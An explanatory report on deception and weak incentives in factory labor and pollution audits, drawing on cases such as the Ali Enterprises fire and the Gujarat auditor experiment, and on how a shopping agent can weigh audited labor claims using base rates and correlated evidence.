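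At almost every site in India and Myanmar, workers said that managers hid adolescents or sent them away during audits. At one Indian mill, managers locked workers under 18 in a room until the auditors left. In Myanmar, some young workers who lived too far away to go home waited in the shade of parked trucks. One said her manager put her on night shifts because auditors came during the day.

Young workers whom auditors could see had to pass as older, and some in India had to memorize a false date of birth. At one Indian facility, all but one of the workers interviewed were one to four years younger than the ages on their proof-of-age certificates. The company denied trying to mislead auditors.

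In Malaysia, the deception mainly concerned migrants who had paid for their jobs. The owner of two factories had asked for video interviews to make sure that nobody had charged the workers. Bangladeshi workers there said that recruitment agents made them state on video that they had paid nothing, and threatened to cancel their flights if they refused. One worker had already paid 140,000 taka, about $1,650.

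Workers sometimes have their own reasons to lie. Many feared that if an audit failed, the factory would lose orders and they would lose their jobs. A few in Myanmar said that managers paid them 10,000 to 30,000 kyat for good answers, which was two to six times the daily minimum wage.

Three manufacturing groups in India, one factory in Myanmar and one in Malaysia denied deceiving auditors. Follow-up audits in Myanmar found no current workers under 18, though one company said part of a factory had "probably" employed workers as young as 15 before its audit. The Myanmar factories may have stopped employing adolescents, or they may have hidden them again.

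Similar accounts come from other countries. Dawn's *Study reveals 'rampant' labour rights abuses in textile factories* describes gatekeepers in Karachi who keep outspoken employees out on audit days. Business and Human Rights Centre's *Thailand* (2025) quotes a Burmese worker whose factory chose which workers would meet the auditors and rehearsed their answers with them.

### Advance notice and places auditors don't see

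Managers can more easily make a factory look compliant if they know when the auditors will come. When Kishore worked for RINA, SA8000 factories had officially unannounced follow-up audits every six months. He and a former colleague said that consultants often arranged the dates with the auditors, and Kishore complained that they postponed visits when a client wasn't ready.

Factories that know only a window of possible audit dates can still deceive auditors. An auditor in Pakistan told Bryher and Kettell that managers prolong the opening meeting while temporary workers leave by the back door.

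A factory that knows when auditors are coming can also make real improvements just for that day, so even an accurate audit report can misrepresent normal conditions. Pakistani workers described factories adding fans and restocking water coolers before visits, according to Business and Human Rights Centre's *Pakistan*. A worker in Myanmar told Transparentem that she had to wear a mask against down feathers only when auditors were due.

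A factory with too many orders may pass some to a subcontractor without telling the brand, so even an accurate audit of the main factory doesn't cover those garments. Tesco, the British supermarket chain, acknowledged in a statement on workers' rights that subcontracting had occurred for "a small number of orders". Transparentem also cites research on consultants who took auditors to well-kept "show factories" instead of the ones they meant to inspect.

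Hiring through labor contractors can hide what workers in an audited factory earn. A manager may pay a contractor a lump sum for 30 workers and say that what each of them earns is the contractor's business. One auditor said that if factories are pressed for those workers' payroll, they may make one up.

### Consultants and bribes

Most Indian factories in the Type Investigations report hired a consultant to prepare them for certification and choose the audit firm. Kishore said the consultants he met were there "to fake it", though good advice could help a factory comply. Of the 13 auditors the reporter asked about consultants, 11 were frustrated by the consultants' power over audit firms. Consultants brought RINA most of its Indian clients, so RINA could lose business if an auditor was strict.

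In January 2010, Kishore failed a knitwear factory that had passed six months earlier. He reported blocked exits, missing fire extinguishers and unpaid overtime. RINA dismissed him that August, saying he had not met its productivity expectations.

Transparentem cites reports of factory staff bribing auditors. Accusing a strict auditor of bribery can also be a way to remove them. The day after Kishore failed the knitwear factory, a consultant wrote to RINA accusing him of demanding favors from manufacturers. Kishore believes the letter was part of a plan to get him fired, and a former colleague found the accusation extremely unlikely. RINA declined to say whether it had received credible allegations against him.

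After his dismissal, Kishore sent SAI dozens of audit reports and internal messages. He alleged that RINA copied text from one report to another, sent too few auditors, and undercounted workers to shorten inspections. SAI cleared RINA in October 2011, saying that copied text doesn't necessarily harm a report, that it had found only one double-booked auditor, and that RINA had dealt with its conflicts of interest. SAI later declined to comment on Kishore's account but said its certification was best equipped to minimize cheating and corruption.

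### The Ali Enterprises fire

Less than a year after SAI cleared RINA, RINA's auditors found Ali Enterprises, a clothing factory in Karachi, safe and sufficiently compliant with SA8000. A few weeks later, on September 11, 2012, a fire there killed more than 250 workers. Barred windows and locked emergency exits trapped them on the top floor. Forensic Architecture, a research agency, later reconstructed the fire and found that a working fire alarm alone could have greatly reduced the number of deaths.

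SAI's own inquiry concluded that the auditors had missed or ignored obvious dangers and accepted fire-training records that were evidently fake. The factory also employed hundreds more people than RINA had recorded, which was the kind of error Kishore had warned SAI about. Former workers said the photographs in the audit report were at least six years old.

RINA maintained that the factory had complied on the day of the audit. RINA and SAI both refused to release the audit report, citing confidentiality. SAI suspended RINA from SA8000 auditing in Pakistan but let it continue elsewhere.

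The factory's deception only partly explains this failure. False training records can mislead a careful auditor, but bars on the windows are hard to miss. An AI agent that checked the certificate on the morning of the fire would have found a genuine document issued by a licensed company.

### How often the information is unreliable

Most audit reports are confidential, so outsiders can rarely study them in bulk. Sarosh Kuruvilla's team at Cornell University spent two years persuading clothing companies, suppliers and others to share their data. The team's summary in The Conversation covers seven years of audits.

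| Where | Audits | Share based on falsified or unreliable information |
|---|---|---|
| China and India | 31,652 | More than half |
| Other countries | 8,806 | At most about 27% |
| All countries | 40,458 | About 45% |

The 27% follows from the other two rows. About 18,200 audits were unreliable in total, at least 15,800 of them in China and India, so no more than 2,400 were elsewhere.

"Unreliable" describes the information used in an audit, such as hours and wage records, not the factory's actual conditions. The summary doesn't give the criteria for calling an audit unreliable. Unreliable audits showed shorter working weeks and much better compliance with wage laws than reliable ones, as one would expect if factories were hiding overtime and underpayment. In one case, a firm audited the same supplier more than once in the same period and reached very different judgments.

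Auditors usually detect false records by looking for inconsistencies between documents, or between the documents and what workers say. If the classification relied on these inconsistencies, it would have counted perfect forgeries as reliable, and the true unreliable share would be higher than 45%.

The 45% is not the share of factories that auditors wrongly passed (the false-pass rate). An auditor may notice the false records and fail the factory, and a factory that falsifies its hours may still meet the rules on, say, fire safety. An auditor can also pass a bad factory whose records are honest, for instance if nobody asks about harassment. The data also count audits, not factories, and some factories have many audits. Transparentem mentions that the Malaysian glove maker Top Glove had 28 in two years.

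Transparentem also cites two older figures of similar size. In a 2018 survey of 203 auditors, 40% said they had met workers who seemed coached. In 2010, the Fair Labor Association, which monitors factories for brands and universities, reported that 40% of the suppliers it audited that year had shown it fake wage records.

### New cases from Thailand, Pakistan and Jordan

In November 2026, the Worker Rights Consortium, an independent labor monitor, accused Tesco and the audit firm Intertek of undermining Burmese migrants' efforts to get redress for forced labor and wage theft (Singsit, *WRC accuses Tesco and Intertek of hiding forced labour at Thai supplier*, 2026). The migrants had worked at V.K. Garment, a factory in the Thai border town of Mae Sot. The Consortium alleges that both companies knew about the abuses (IBTimes UK, *Workers Making Tesco Clothing Say They Worked 99-Hour Weeks*,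 2026). The High Court will decide whether 129 workers, who say they worked up to 99 hours a week for as little as £4 a day, can sue in England.

Partners for Dignity & Rights' *Checking Boxes, Cheating Workers* (2025) alleges that Intertek wrote up one audit of the factory in three different ways and breached workers' confidentiality. In Labour Behind the Label's *Intertek and the failures of social auditing*, former workers say the auditors promised to protect them, but managers fired those who had reported abuses. If so, the interviews did get workers to report abuses, and the audit failed at a later stage.

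The companies' 2022 replies to the lawsuit don't address the new accusation. Tesco said it would have ended the relationship immediately if it had identified such problems at the time, The Retail Bulletin reported. Intertek denied liability, according to Leigh Day, the workers' law firm. It argued that it had no contract with the factory or the workers, and that its Thai company had followed industry standards and used Tesco-approved auditors. V.K. Garment's managing director called the allegations "hearsay" and said conditions followed Thai law, according to Business and Human Rights Centre's *UK*.

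Bryher and Kettell's report, published in July 2026, draws on off-site interviews with 255 workers from eight Pakistani factories that supply global brands. The share of workers who earned less than the law required depended on how the researchers measured it:

| Legal requirement | Workers paid less |
|---|---|
| Minimum wage for unskilled work | 6% |
| Minimum wage for the worker's skill level | 44% |
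| Minimum for the skill level plus overtime owed | 65% |

An auditor who checked wages only against the unskilled minimum would find few violations, even in accurate payroll records. Some of the underpayment may come from confusion about how to classify workers by skill, which the Fair Labor Association's *Challenges in minimum wage compliance and wage deductions* (2025) lists among Pakistan's long-standing problems.

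The brands' own checks produced conflicting results. Next reported that a joint investigation had found the factory US Apparel compliant, though Next still had concerns about inconsistent attendance and payroll records. H&M found gaps in pay at the same factory and reported that workers had received three months of back pay. Levi's said its assessment of another factory, Artistic Milliners, did not support the workers' accounts. Carrefour's survey at Tauseef Enterprises largely supported what workers there had said, although Tauseef disputed all the findings.

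Labour Behind the Label campaigns for garment workers, and the eight factories may not be typical, because legal-aid staff chose ones near their offices where they could reach workers. But the interviews also produced some good results, such as at Interloop, where only 7% of workers reported earning less than the minimum for their skill level and the factory paid double for overtime.

Social audits in Jordan's garment industry miss restrictive and unsafe conditions in dormitories linked to factories, according to a University of Nottingham study reported in Business and Human Rights Centre's *Jordan*. Migrant workers helped the study map how the industry controls their lives after work (Ndure, 2026, *Report reveals hidden cost of Jordan's garment industry*). An audit that covers only the factory floor would miss dormitory conditions even if the factory made no attempt to deceive the auditor.

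In an article republished by El Obrero, the study's researchers credit Better Work, a monitoring program linked to the International Labour Organization, with improving recruitment practices, but argue that it left the basis of Jordan's migrant labor system largely untouched. Better Work (2025) claims broader gains over 17 years, including better working conditions. The program paused its work in Jordan in June 2025 because of a funding cut.

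### When audits help

Even the auditors who criticized the system to Bryher and Kettell thought audits had some use, such as showing brands where the risks are. Audits work best for visible hazards. An auditor can find a blocked exit without asking a frightened worker to confirm it, and can see whether the factory has cleared it. Coercion and wage theft are harder to find because the evidence is mainly testimony and manager-controlled records.

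More thorough audits find more problems. After one of Transparentem's investigations, two groups of auditors visited the same worksite. One interviewed 135 workers in four hours and found no major problem that needed immediate correction. The other interviewed 210 workers over two and a half days, averaging 30 minutes per individual interview, and found several major problems. If the faster team had five people interviewing workers one at a time, its interviews would have averaged less than nine minutes.

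Studies differ on whether monitored factories improve. In *Beyond Symbolic Responses to Private Politics*, Hugill, Short and Toffel (2016) identified conditions under which codes of conduct and monitoring are more likely to accompany better labor standards. In *Field Opacity and Practice-Outcome Decoupling* (Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard), Kuruvilla and colleagues studied two brands' Chinese suppliers and found that the brands' audit scores did not lead to better compliance on wages, hours, overtime pay or social security.

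Some recent improvements began with outside investigations instead of routine audits. After Transparentem reported on Taiwan's textile industry in 2025, suppliers and some of their buyers agreed to return recruitment fees to migrant workers. They had repaid more than $4 million of almost $6 million by July 2026, according to Transparentem's *On the Mend* (2026). In Pakistan, Bryher and Kettell confirmed that Stylers International, a factory named in their study, had started paying double for overtime, though workers said it still hadn't registered them for social security.

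### Which labor claims an audit can support

How far an agent can rely on an audit depends on the exact claim. The ratings below are judgments based on these cases and assume a competent auditor who reports honestly.

| Claim | Support from a typical audit | What the audit can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fire exits were clear on the day of the visit | Good | Changes made just for the visit |
| Workers receive contracts and payslips | Fair | Workers who signed papers but got no copy |
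| The factory pays the legal minimum wage | Fair if the hours are reliable | Deleted overtime, wrong skill levels |
| No underage workers | Weak | Hidden workers, false identity papers |
| Nobody paid for a job | Weak | Fees paid abroad, coerced statements |
| Overtime is voluntary and nobody faces harassment | Weak | Workers who fear dismissal |
| Workers have decent housing | None if the audit leaves out dormitories | Locked gates, unsafe rooms |

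Longer interviews away from the factory could strengthen the weak entries, but they can't work everywhere. In the Chinese region of Xinjiang, surveillance and the harassment of auditors can keep workers from speaking freely, according to *Uncovering Audit Deception* (Broach, 2022).

A claim about a "living wage" also depends on who defines it. SA8000 requires factories to pay one within two years of certification. Type Investigations obtained audit reports from two factories in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu in which the auditors had set the living wage at $60 and $80 a month. The factories' lowest-paid workers earned just over the legal minimum of $120, so the auditors reported that both factories exceeded the requirement. The Asia Floor Wage Alliance, a labor group, put a living wage in India at $390. An agent that accepted "pays more than a living wage" from either report would reward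 a factory whose lowest-paid workers earned less than a third of the Alliance's figure, even if every wage record was accurate.

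## Changing who chooses, pays and checks the auditor

An audit firm that depends on factories for its income has an incentive to audit them leniently. Researchers in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, worked with the pollution regulator to remove that incentive and measured how audits changed.

### The Gujarat experiment

From 1996, Gujarat required many highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to the regulator. The rules let the regulator ban auditors who filed false reports, but plants still shopped around for an auditor who would report favorably. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors were therefore probably skipping measurements and making up the numbers.

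Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment with 473 plants, most of them in the textile industry. They left 240 plants in the existing system as a control group and randomly chose 233 for a treatment group with new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
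- The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning. These back-checks covered the same pollutants at the same spots, typically 10 days after the audit.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

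Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked some control plants without telling the auditors in advance.

The readings for airborne particles show how the old system worked. The legal limit was 150 milligrams per cubic meter. Auditors of control plants reported 73% of readings between 75% and 100% of that limit, a range where a plant looks legal without looking suspiciously clean. The back-checks found only 19% of readings in that range. They found 59% over the limit, compared with 7% in the auditors' reports.

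The next table covers all the pollutants. Its figures come from the published estimates.

| | Control plants | Treatment plants |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the limit, according to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |
| Share of excessive readings that auditors passed | At least 65% | At least 14% |

In the control group, 29% of readings were false passes, and the new rules cut that share by about 80%. The last row gives the false-pass rate. About 44% of the control plants' readings were really over the limit, and auditors passed 29 of every 44 such readings. The true rates could be higher, because any readings that auditors wrongly failed would cancel out some false passes in these totals. Pollution also varies from day to day, so auditors may have reported some of the mismatched readings honestly.

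### The same auditors told the truth more often

The more honest audit firms might have volunteered for the treatment group. The experiment would then have shown only that some firms are better than others, which wouldn't help a regulator who has to work with all of them.

But some firms audited plants in both groups, 9 of the 42 firms in the first year and 15 of the 34 in the second. Duflo and colleagues compared each of these firms' reports across the two groups and found that the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a legal reading at a treatment plant than at a control plant, slightly more than the 15-point difference across all firms. So the new rules changed how firms behaved. Higher income alone can't explain the change, since a firm could have spent the extra money on better work at all its plants.

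This comparison uses only the auditors' reports. When the researchers also subtracted the back-check readings, the difference within firms was in the same direction but wasn't statistically significant, partly because far fewer readings had a back-check.

The experiment can't show which of the new rules mattered most, because every plant in the treatment group got all of them and the sample was too small to test each one separately. The rules probably also depend on each other. An auditor who is paid more can still invent readings if nobody checks them. Back-checks do little if plants can keep hiring the most lenient firm. And a randomly assigned auditor will still skimp on measurements if the fee doesn't cover their cost.

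Two comparisons hint at the effects of individual rules. When accuracy pay began, the pollution that auditors reported at treatment plants rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely readings vary), while reports from control plants stayed flat. Audit firms also reported more accurately at control plants that had recently been back-checked. Neither comparison was randomized, so a clothing brand that copied only one of the rules couldn't count on getting Gujarat's results.

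### What the plants did about it

About six months after the last audits, pollution at the treatment plants was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the control plants. Nearly all the improvement was in wastewater. A few extremely dirty control plants account for part of the difference, which shrinks to 0.11 when the researchers cap the highest 1% of readings.

The share of readings within the legal limit barely rose, because the dirtiest plants made most of the pollution cuts. These plants had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases when a plant was over 10 times the limit, but in fewer than 10% when it was up to 1.5 times over the limit.

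More frequent government inspections did less to reduce pollution. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), a report by the same researchers for 3ie, a nonprofit that funds evaluations, describes a parallel test that doubled inspections from about two a year to four. Inspectors cited more violations, but in a preliminary analysis pollution didn't fall significantly.

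Duflo and colleagues estimate that the audit reform cost about $1,300 per plant and had benefits of $7,300, though they call these numbers far from definitive. They also warn that back-checkers might start colluding with auditors if the system ran longer.

Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment of auditors in 2015, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* reports that the regulator also followed the advice to set auditors' fees in advance. India's national audit rules of 2025 also call for random selection and bar auditors with ties to a project, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. But Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) notes that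 the rules don't mention conflicts of interest from how auditors are paid, and leave fees to later guidelines.

### Which labor auditors report fewer violations

Evidence about labor auditors comes mainly from their own records. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analyzed 16,795 audits that one large audit company conducted at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. They compared different audits of the same factory, so lasting differences between factories, such as their industry, don't distort the results. The average audit reported 6.5 violations.

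| Difference between audits | Change in violations reported |
|---|---|
| The factory or its agent paid, instead of the brand | 8% fewer |
| The team included someone who had audited the factory before | 4% fewer |
| The team was all women, instead of all men | About 5% more |
| The team was mixed, instead of all men | 7% more |
| The team's best-trained member had taken seven more courses | About one more violation |
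| The visit was unannounced | No statistically significant change |

The 8% is about half a violation per audit, which is small next to the changes in Gujarat. One possible reason is that brands in these data nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay. Unlike plants in Gujarat, a factory that received the bill usually couldn't shop for a lenient auditor. If so, who chooses the auditor matters more than who pays, but the two studies measured different things and can't settle the question.

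Short and colleagues had no back-checks, so they could count the violations auditors reported but not the ones auditors missed. A longer list of violations usually suggests a more careful audit, but it could also come from a strict team recording trivial faults that another team would let go. They also found that factories had fewer reported violations with each successive audit, but the factories may have either improved or learned what to hide.

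Unannounced visits turned up 0.2 more violations on average than announced ones, a difference that could be due to chance. This is surprising, given how much factories can do with a few weeks' notice. Surprise visits may not help much if factories keep false payroll records ready all year.

### Ratings with and without a threat

Even an accurate audit may change nothing if failing has no consequences for the factory. *Cooperation and Punishment in Regulating Labor Standards* (Amengual and Distelhorst, 2020) studied this with data from the clothing retailer Gap on 1,366 supplier factories in 33 countries from 2010 to 2019. Gap's own staff did most of the audits. A computer calculated a score from the violations they found, and factories that scored below a cutoff failed.

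Until mid-2016, a factory that failed got advice and closer monitoring, but rarely lost Gap's business. After that, Gap's purchasing managers also warned failing factories that they could lose their orders, and Gap dropped more of those that failed repeatedly.

Amengual and Distelhorst compared factories just below the cutoff with those just above it. Two factories a point apart are nearly the same, and a box left in front of an exit on audit day might decide which one fails. If factories that barely failed do better in the next audit than those that barely passed, the failing grade is the likely cause.

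| | Advice only, 2010–2014 | Advice and a threat, 2016–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of failing on the next score | −1.2 points | +11.6 points |
| 95% confidence interval | −4.0 to 1.6 | 2.8 to 20.4 |

So failing an audit made no detectable difference when Gap only offered help. With the threat, failing raised the next score by 0.8 standard deviations and the chance of passing the next audit by 22 percentage points. Gap changed its scoring system in 2015, and the estimate for the short period between that change and the first threats is too imprecise to be useful.

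A threat also gives factories more reason to deceive the auditor, which could raise scores without improving conditions. Amengual and Distelhorst repeated the analysis using only audits by the monitoring program Better Work, whose auditors come unannounced and generally don't know the details of Gap's ratings. The effect of failing was larger, about 29 points, but it came from just 38 audits and could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 53. This result makes bias among Gap's own auditors an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't rule out better concealment, since a factory can show Better Work the same false records.

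The threat worked mainly on factories that had supplied Gap for at least six years. In the published version of the study, *Cooperation and punishment in managing social performance*, Amengual and Distelhorst (2025) add that it also worked better where suppliers faced more competition. Gap often buys more than a third of a factory's output, so a factory that loses its orders loses much of its business. A small brand has less power over a factory, and one shopper's agent has almost none unless many other agents react to the same audit.

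The factories did not reach full compliance either. Those that failed an audit after the threats began averaged about 22 violations at that audit and about 16 at the next. The most serious violations fell from 0.8 per factory to 0.2.

### Programs that workers help enforce

Auditors spend a day or two in a factory, while workers are there all year. In the Fair Food Program, which the Coalition of Immokalee Workers started in Florida's tomato fields, farmworkers learn their rights during paid hours and can report abuses to a hotline at any time. Participating restaurant chains and supermarkets pay a small premium for the tomatoes and agree not to buy from farms the program suspends. A farm can therefore lose customers because of a complaint, much as a factory could lose Gap's orders by failing an audit.

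The International Accord applies similar ideas to fire and building safety in clothing factories. It grew out of an agreement that brands and unions signed in 2013, after the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed more than 1,100 workers. Independent engineers inspect the factories, workers can file safety complaints, and unions can take a brand to arbitration if it breaks its promises. Such a program is expensive, and Short and colleagues write that the brands agreed to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on repairs and fire safety.

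Both programs combine inspectors whom the factory doesn't hire with a real loss for factories that fail, features that worked in Gujarat and at Gap. They also add a source of information that managers can't easily stage for a visit. But farms and factories weren't assigned to the programs at random, so it's hard to separate the programs' effects from those of other changes, such as the public attention that followed Rana Plaza.

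There is experimental evidence on a milder form of worker involvement. Boudreau (2021) tested an effort by multinational buyers to strengthen worker safety committees in Bangladeshi clothing factories. Conditions improved only in factories that were already well managed, with no apparent loss of efficiency. Workers in badly managed factories became less satisfied with their jobs.

Few products are made under programs like the Accord. Re:Structure Lab's *Cooperation and Punishment in Private Regulation of Labor Standards* notes that enforceable agreements, like all other alternatives to brands' own codes and audits, have not grown to a significant scale.

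### From pollution to wages

Gujarat's reform gave auditors a reason to report what they found. It would help less with audits of wages and working hours, where managers may hide the truth from even an honest auditor by falsifying records or coaching workers.

Back-checks suit pollution because a second technician can take another sample from the same chimney. With working hours, both auditors may read the same forged record, and paying for accuracy could then reward auditors who believe it. Adnan, the clothes presser in Pakistan, worked 66 hours a week. If his factory's records showed 48, an auditor who talked with him away from the factory would report 66, and a back-checker who relied on the records would report 48. Under Gujarat's pay rule, errors like this could put the careful auditor in the 35,000-rupee group, while one who copied the records would match the back-check and could earn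 52,500.

To avoid this, the back-checker would need a method harder to fool than the original audit, such as interviews outside the factory. That costs more than a second water sample. Amengual and Distelhorst add that audits are poorly suited to detecting some violations, such as interference with the right to join a union.

The reform should carry over better to hazards that anyone can see, such as missing fire extinguishers or barred windows. An exit can be clear on Monday and blocked the next week, so one mismatch wouldn't prove that the auditor lied. But an auditor who reports clear exits at 50 factories, when back-checkers find a third of those exits blocked, is probably careless or dishonest.

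Gujarat's regulator could also have a plant's electricity cut off. A private labor code has no such enforcement, so better labor audits would improve conditions only if brands or other buyers acted on the results.

### What an agent should ask about an auditor

"Independently audited" can describe a firm that the factory picked, paid and expected on a known date. An agent can learn more from the details:

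| Question | Most reassuring answer | Evidence that it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor? | Someone with no stake in the result, at random | Strong for Gujarat's whole package, but nobody has measured this part alone |
| Who paid? | A common fund, at a fixed fee that covers the work | Part of Gujarat's package; labor auditors reported 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid |
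| Did the factory know the date? | No | Many accounts of managers preparing for visits, but no clear difference in Short and colleagues' data |
| Does anyone recheck the auditor's work? | Yes, at random and with a method that suits the claim | Part of Gujarat's package, with weaker evidence for its separate effect |

An auditor that the brand chose and paid falls somewhere in between. The brand wants to know about dangers that could embarrass it, but it also wants to sell the jacket. Knowing what happens after a failed audit would also help, because Gap's ratings had no visible effect until factories could lose orders.

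A seller can misreport who chose, paid and checked the auditor as easily as it can misreport wages, so an agent should get this information from the audit firm or certification program where it can. If the information isn't available, the agent shouldn't assume that the auditor was independent of the factory or that anyone checked its work.

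## How much weight an agent should give a claim

After reading a jacket's labor claim and learning what it can about any audit behind the claim, an agent has to decide how many euros to add to the jacket's score. The simple scoring rule adds the full 12 euros for any claim. A better rule multiplies the 12 euros by the probability that the claim is true.

### From a claim to a probability

Bayes' theorem gives that probability. It is easiest to use with odds, meaning the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

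odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds that a claim is true by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) uses this rule as its standard of rational updating. Because the rule only multiplies, the order in which the evidence arrives doesn't affect the final odds.

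Suppose 30 out of 100 jacket factories provide decent labor conditions, and all 30 advertise it. If half of the other 70 make the same claim, 65 factories make it, and it is true of 30 of them, or 46%. The claim therefore raises the probability that a factory has decent conditions from 30% to 46%. A factory with decent conditions is twice as likely to make the claim as one without them, so the likelihood ratio is 2, and the odds rise from 30:70 to 60:70.

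The claim is then worth 46% of 12 euros, or about 5.50 euros. In the scoring rule, the agent replaces each reported level r with E, the level it expects after weighing the evidence:

score = v₁E₁ + v₂E₂ + … + vₙEₙ − p

The agent now treats the 80-euro jacket as if it cost about 74.50 euros, so that jacket barely beats the 75-euro jacket without a claim. If all the bad factories make the claim too, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 30%. The claim is then worth 3.60 euros, and the agent buys the cheaper jacket.

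People often leave out the starting odds, a mistake called base-rate neglect. *Two base rates, two weights* (2026) traces the idea to experiments by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in 1973. An agent that made this mistake would take a likelihood ratio of 2 to mean that the claim was 67% likely to be true, and would overpay by about 2.50 euros. *CogBias* (2026) cites research from 2024 in which GPT-4 neglected base rates about as often as people do.

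The probability that a claim is true depends heavily on the starting figure, the share of factories that comply. With the same likelihood ratio of 2, a claim would be true 18% of the time if 10% of factories complied, and 75% of the time if 60% did. The starting figure also has to use the same standard as the claim. In Bryher and Kettell's interviews in Pakistan, the share of underpaid workers ranged from 6% to 65% depending on which legal requirement the researchers applied.

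### What a passed audit adds

Now suppose that every seller makes the claim, and that an audit passes 95% of compliant factories and 50% of non-compliant ones. The likelihood ratio of a pass is 95/50, or 1.9. A pass raises the probability of compliance from 30% to 45%, and the claim's value from 3.60 to about 5.40 euros.

A failed audit is much stronger evidence than a passed one. Only 5% of compliant factories fail, compared with 50% of noncompliant ones, so a fail lowers the probability that a factory is compliant from 30% to 4%. But sellers rarely advertise a fail. If a factory can commission two audits and publish only the better result, a noncompliant factory has a 75% chance of getting at least one pass, assuming the audits' errors are independent. A published pass then raises the probability of compliance from 30% to only 36%.

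The value of a pass depends mainly on the false-pass rate, which was 50% in this example. In the table, the other figures are unchanged and the false-pass rates come from earlier cases.

| False-pass rate | Where the rate comes from | Chance that the claim is true after a pass | Value of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | Gujarat's pollution audits under the new rules | 74% | 8.93 euros |
| 50% | The example | 45% | 5.39 euros |
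| 65% | Gujarat's pollution audits under the old rules | 39% | 4.62 euros |
| 88% | Fake products submitted to Energy Star | 32% | 3.80 euros |

*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) explains that a claim gains credibility by passing a test that would probably have exposed a flaw if there was one. The philosopher Deborah Mayo calls this idea severe testing. Energy Star's old application process would probably not have exposed a flaw, so its approval was worth only 20 cents.

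None of these rates comes from a wage audit, the two Gujarat figures are minimums, and Kuruvilla's 45% isn't a false-pass rate. To estimate a false-pass rate for wages, researchers could find underpaying factories by another method, such as interviews away from the workplace, and count how many had passed their last audit. If 13 of 20 had passed, the estimated rate would be 65%.

This rate differs from the share of passing factories that are bad. In the example, half of the bad factories pass, but 55% of the factories that pass are bad, because there were more bad factories than good ones to begin with.

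### When two audits count as one

A second pass raises the probability from 45% to 61% if the two audits' errors are independent. If both auditors accept the same false payroll records, every bad factory that passed once will pass again, and the probability stays at 45%.

Many real cases fall in between, often because the agent doesn't know how good an audit program is. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) models partial trust as a mixture of two possibilities, one where the source works as described and one where it works some other way. An agent might think a program is equally likely to pass 10% or 90% of bad factories. The average is 50%, so one pass still raises the probability to 45%. A second pass from the same program raises it only to 49%, because if the program is lax, it was probably lax both times.

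Treating related sources as independent is called correlation neglect. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes it as mistaking agreement between sources for independent corroboration. A shopping agent could easily make this mistake if it found "fairly paid workers" on the brand's website, in a reseller's listing and in a catalog, all copied from one press release.

For measurements with errors of equal size that follow a normal distribution, k related sources are worth

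k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.5, two sources are worth 1.3 independent ones and ten are worth 1.8. No number of additional sources could be worth more than 2. The formula isn't exact for audits that end in a pass or a fail, but the same limit on repetition applies.

Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, cite this formula and test whether telling a model to count each source once improves its judgment. Two sources each sent three reports about a hidden yes-or-no fact, and each report was right 65% of the time. The researchers told the models how closely each source's reports were related, so the models' answers could be compared with an exact correct answer. They found that three matching reports from one source are worth 3 independent reports if their errors are unrelated,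 1.7 if the correlation is 0.3, and 1 if the reports are copies.

When the errors were unrelated, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave almost exactly right answers before they received the instruction. They then followed it perfectly, and their answers got worse because it made them discard good evidence. The instruction also made Claude Haiku 5.5's answers worse when the reports were unrelated, but improved them when the reports were copies. A shopping agent should therefore count copied claims once but give some extra weight to a second audit that used a different method.

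The agent first has to recognize which claims are copies. *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (2026) describes earlier work that detected copying between websites from the false values they shared. If three shops all place a factory in the same wrong town, they probably got the location from one source. The paper adds that AI agents built on the same base model also tend to make the same errors, so agreement among three such agents is weaker evidence for a claim than agreement among three independent experts.

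### How sellers respond to the discount

So far we have treated the share of bad factories that lie as fixed. In practice, sellers can see what a claim earns and change what they write, without an expert's help. In most of the settings tested in *How Strategic Agents Respond* (2025), people who followed advice from language models raised their scores about as much as a theoretical model predicted.

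Suppose the 30% of factories that comply spend 6 euros a jacket on compliance, and the others would have to spend 15, so those others choose only between making a false claim and making none. A seller can raise its price by whatever extra the agent will pay for the claim. A false claim costs 0.50 euros to prepare and carries an expected penalty of 5 euros, for a total of 5.50 euros.

Faking a claim costs a seller 5.50 euros. If 30% of the non-compliant sellers lied, 59% of claims would be true and a claim would be worth 7.06 euros. Each liar would make 1.56 euros, so more sellers would start lying and the claim would lose value. If 80% lied, a claim would be worth only 4.19 euros, and each liar would lose 1.31 euros. The market settles where a claim is worth the 5.50 euros it costs to fake. About half of the non-compliant sellers then lie, and 46% of claims are true.

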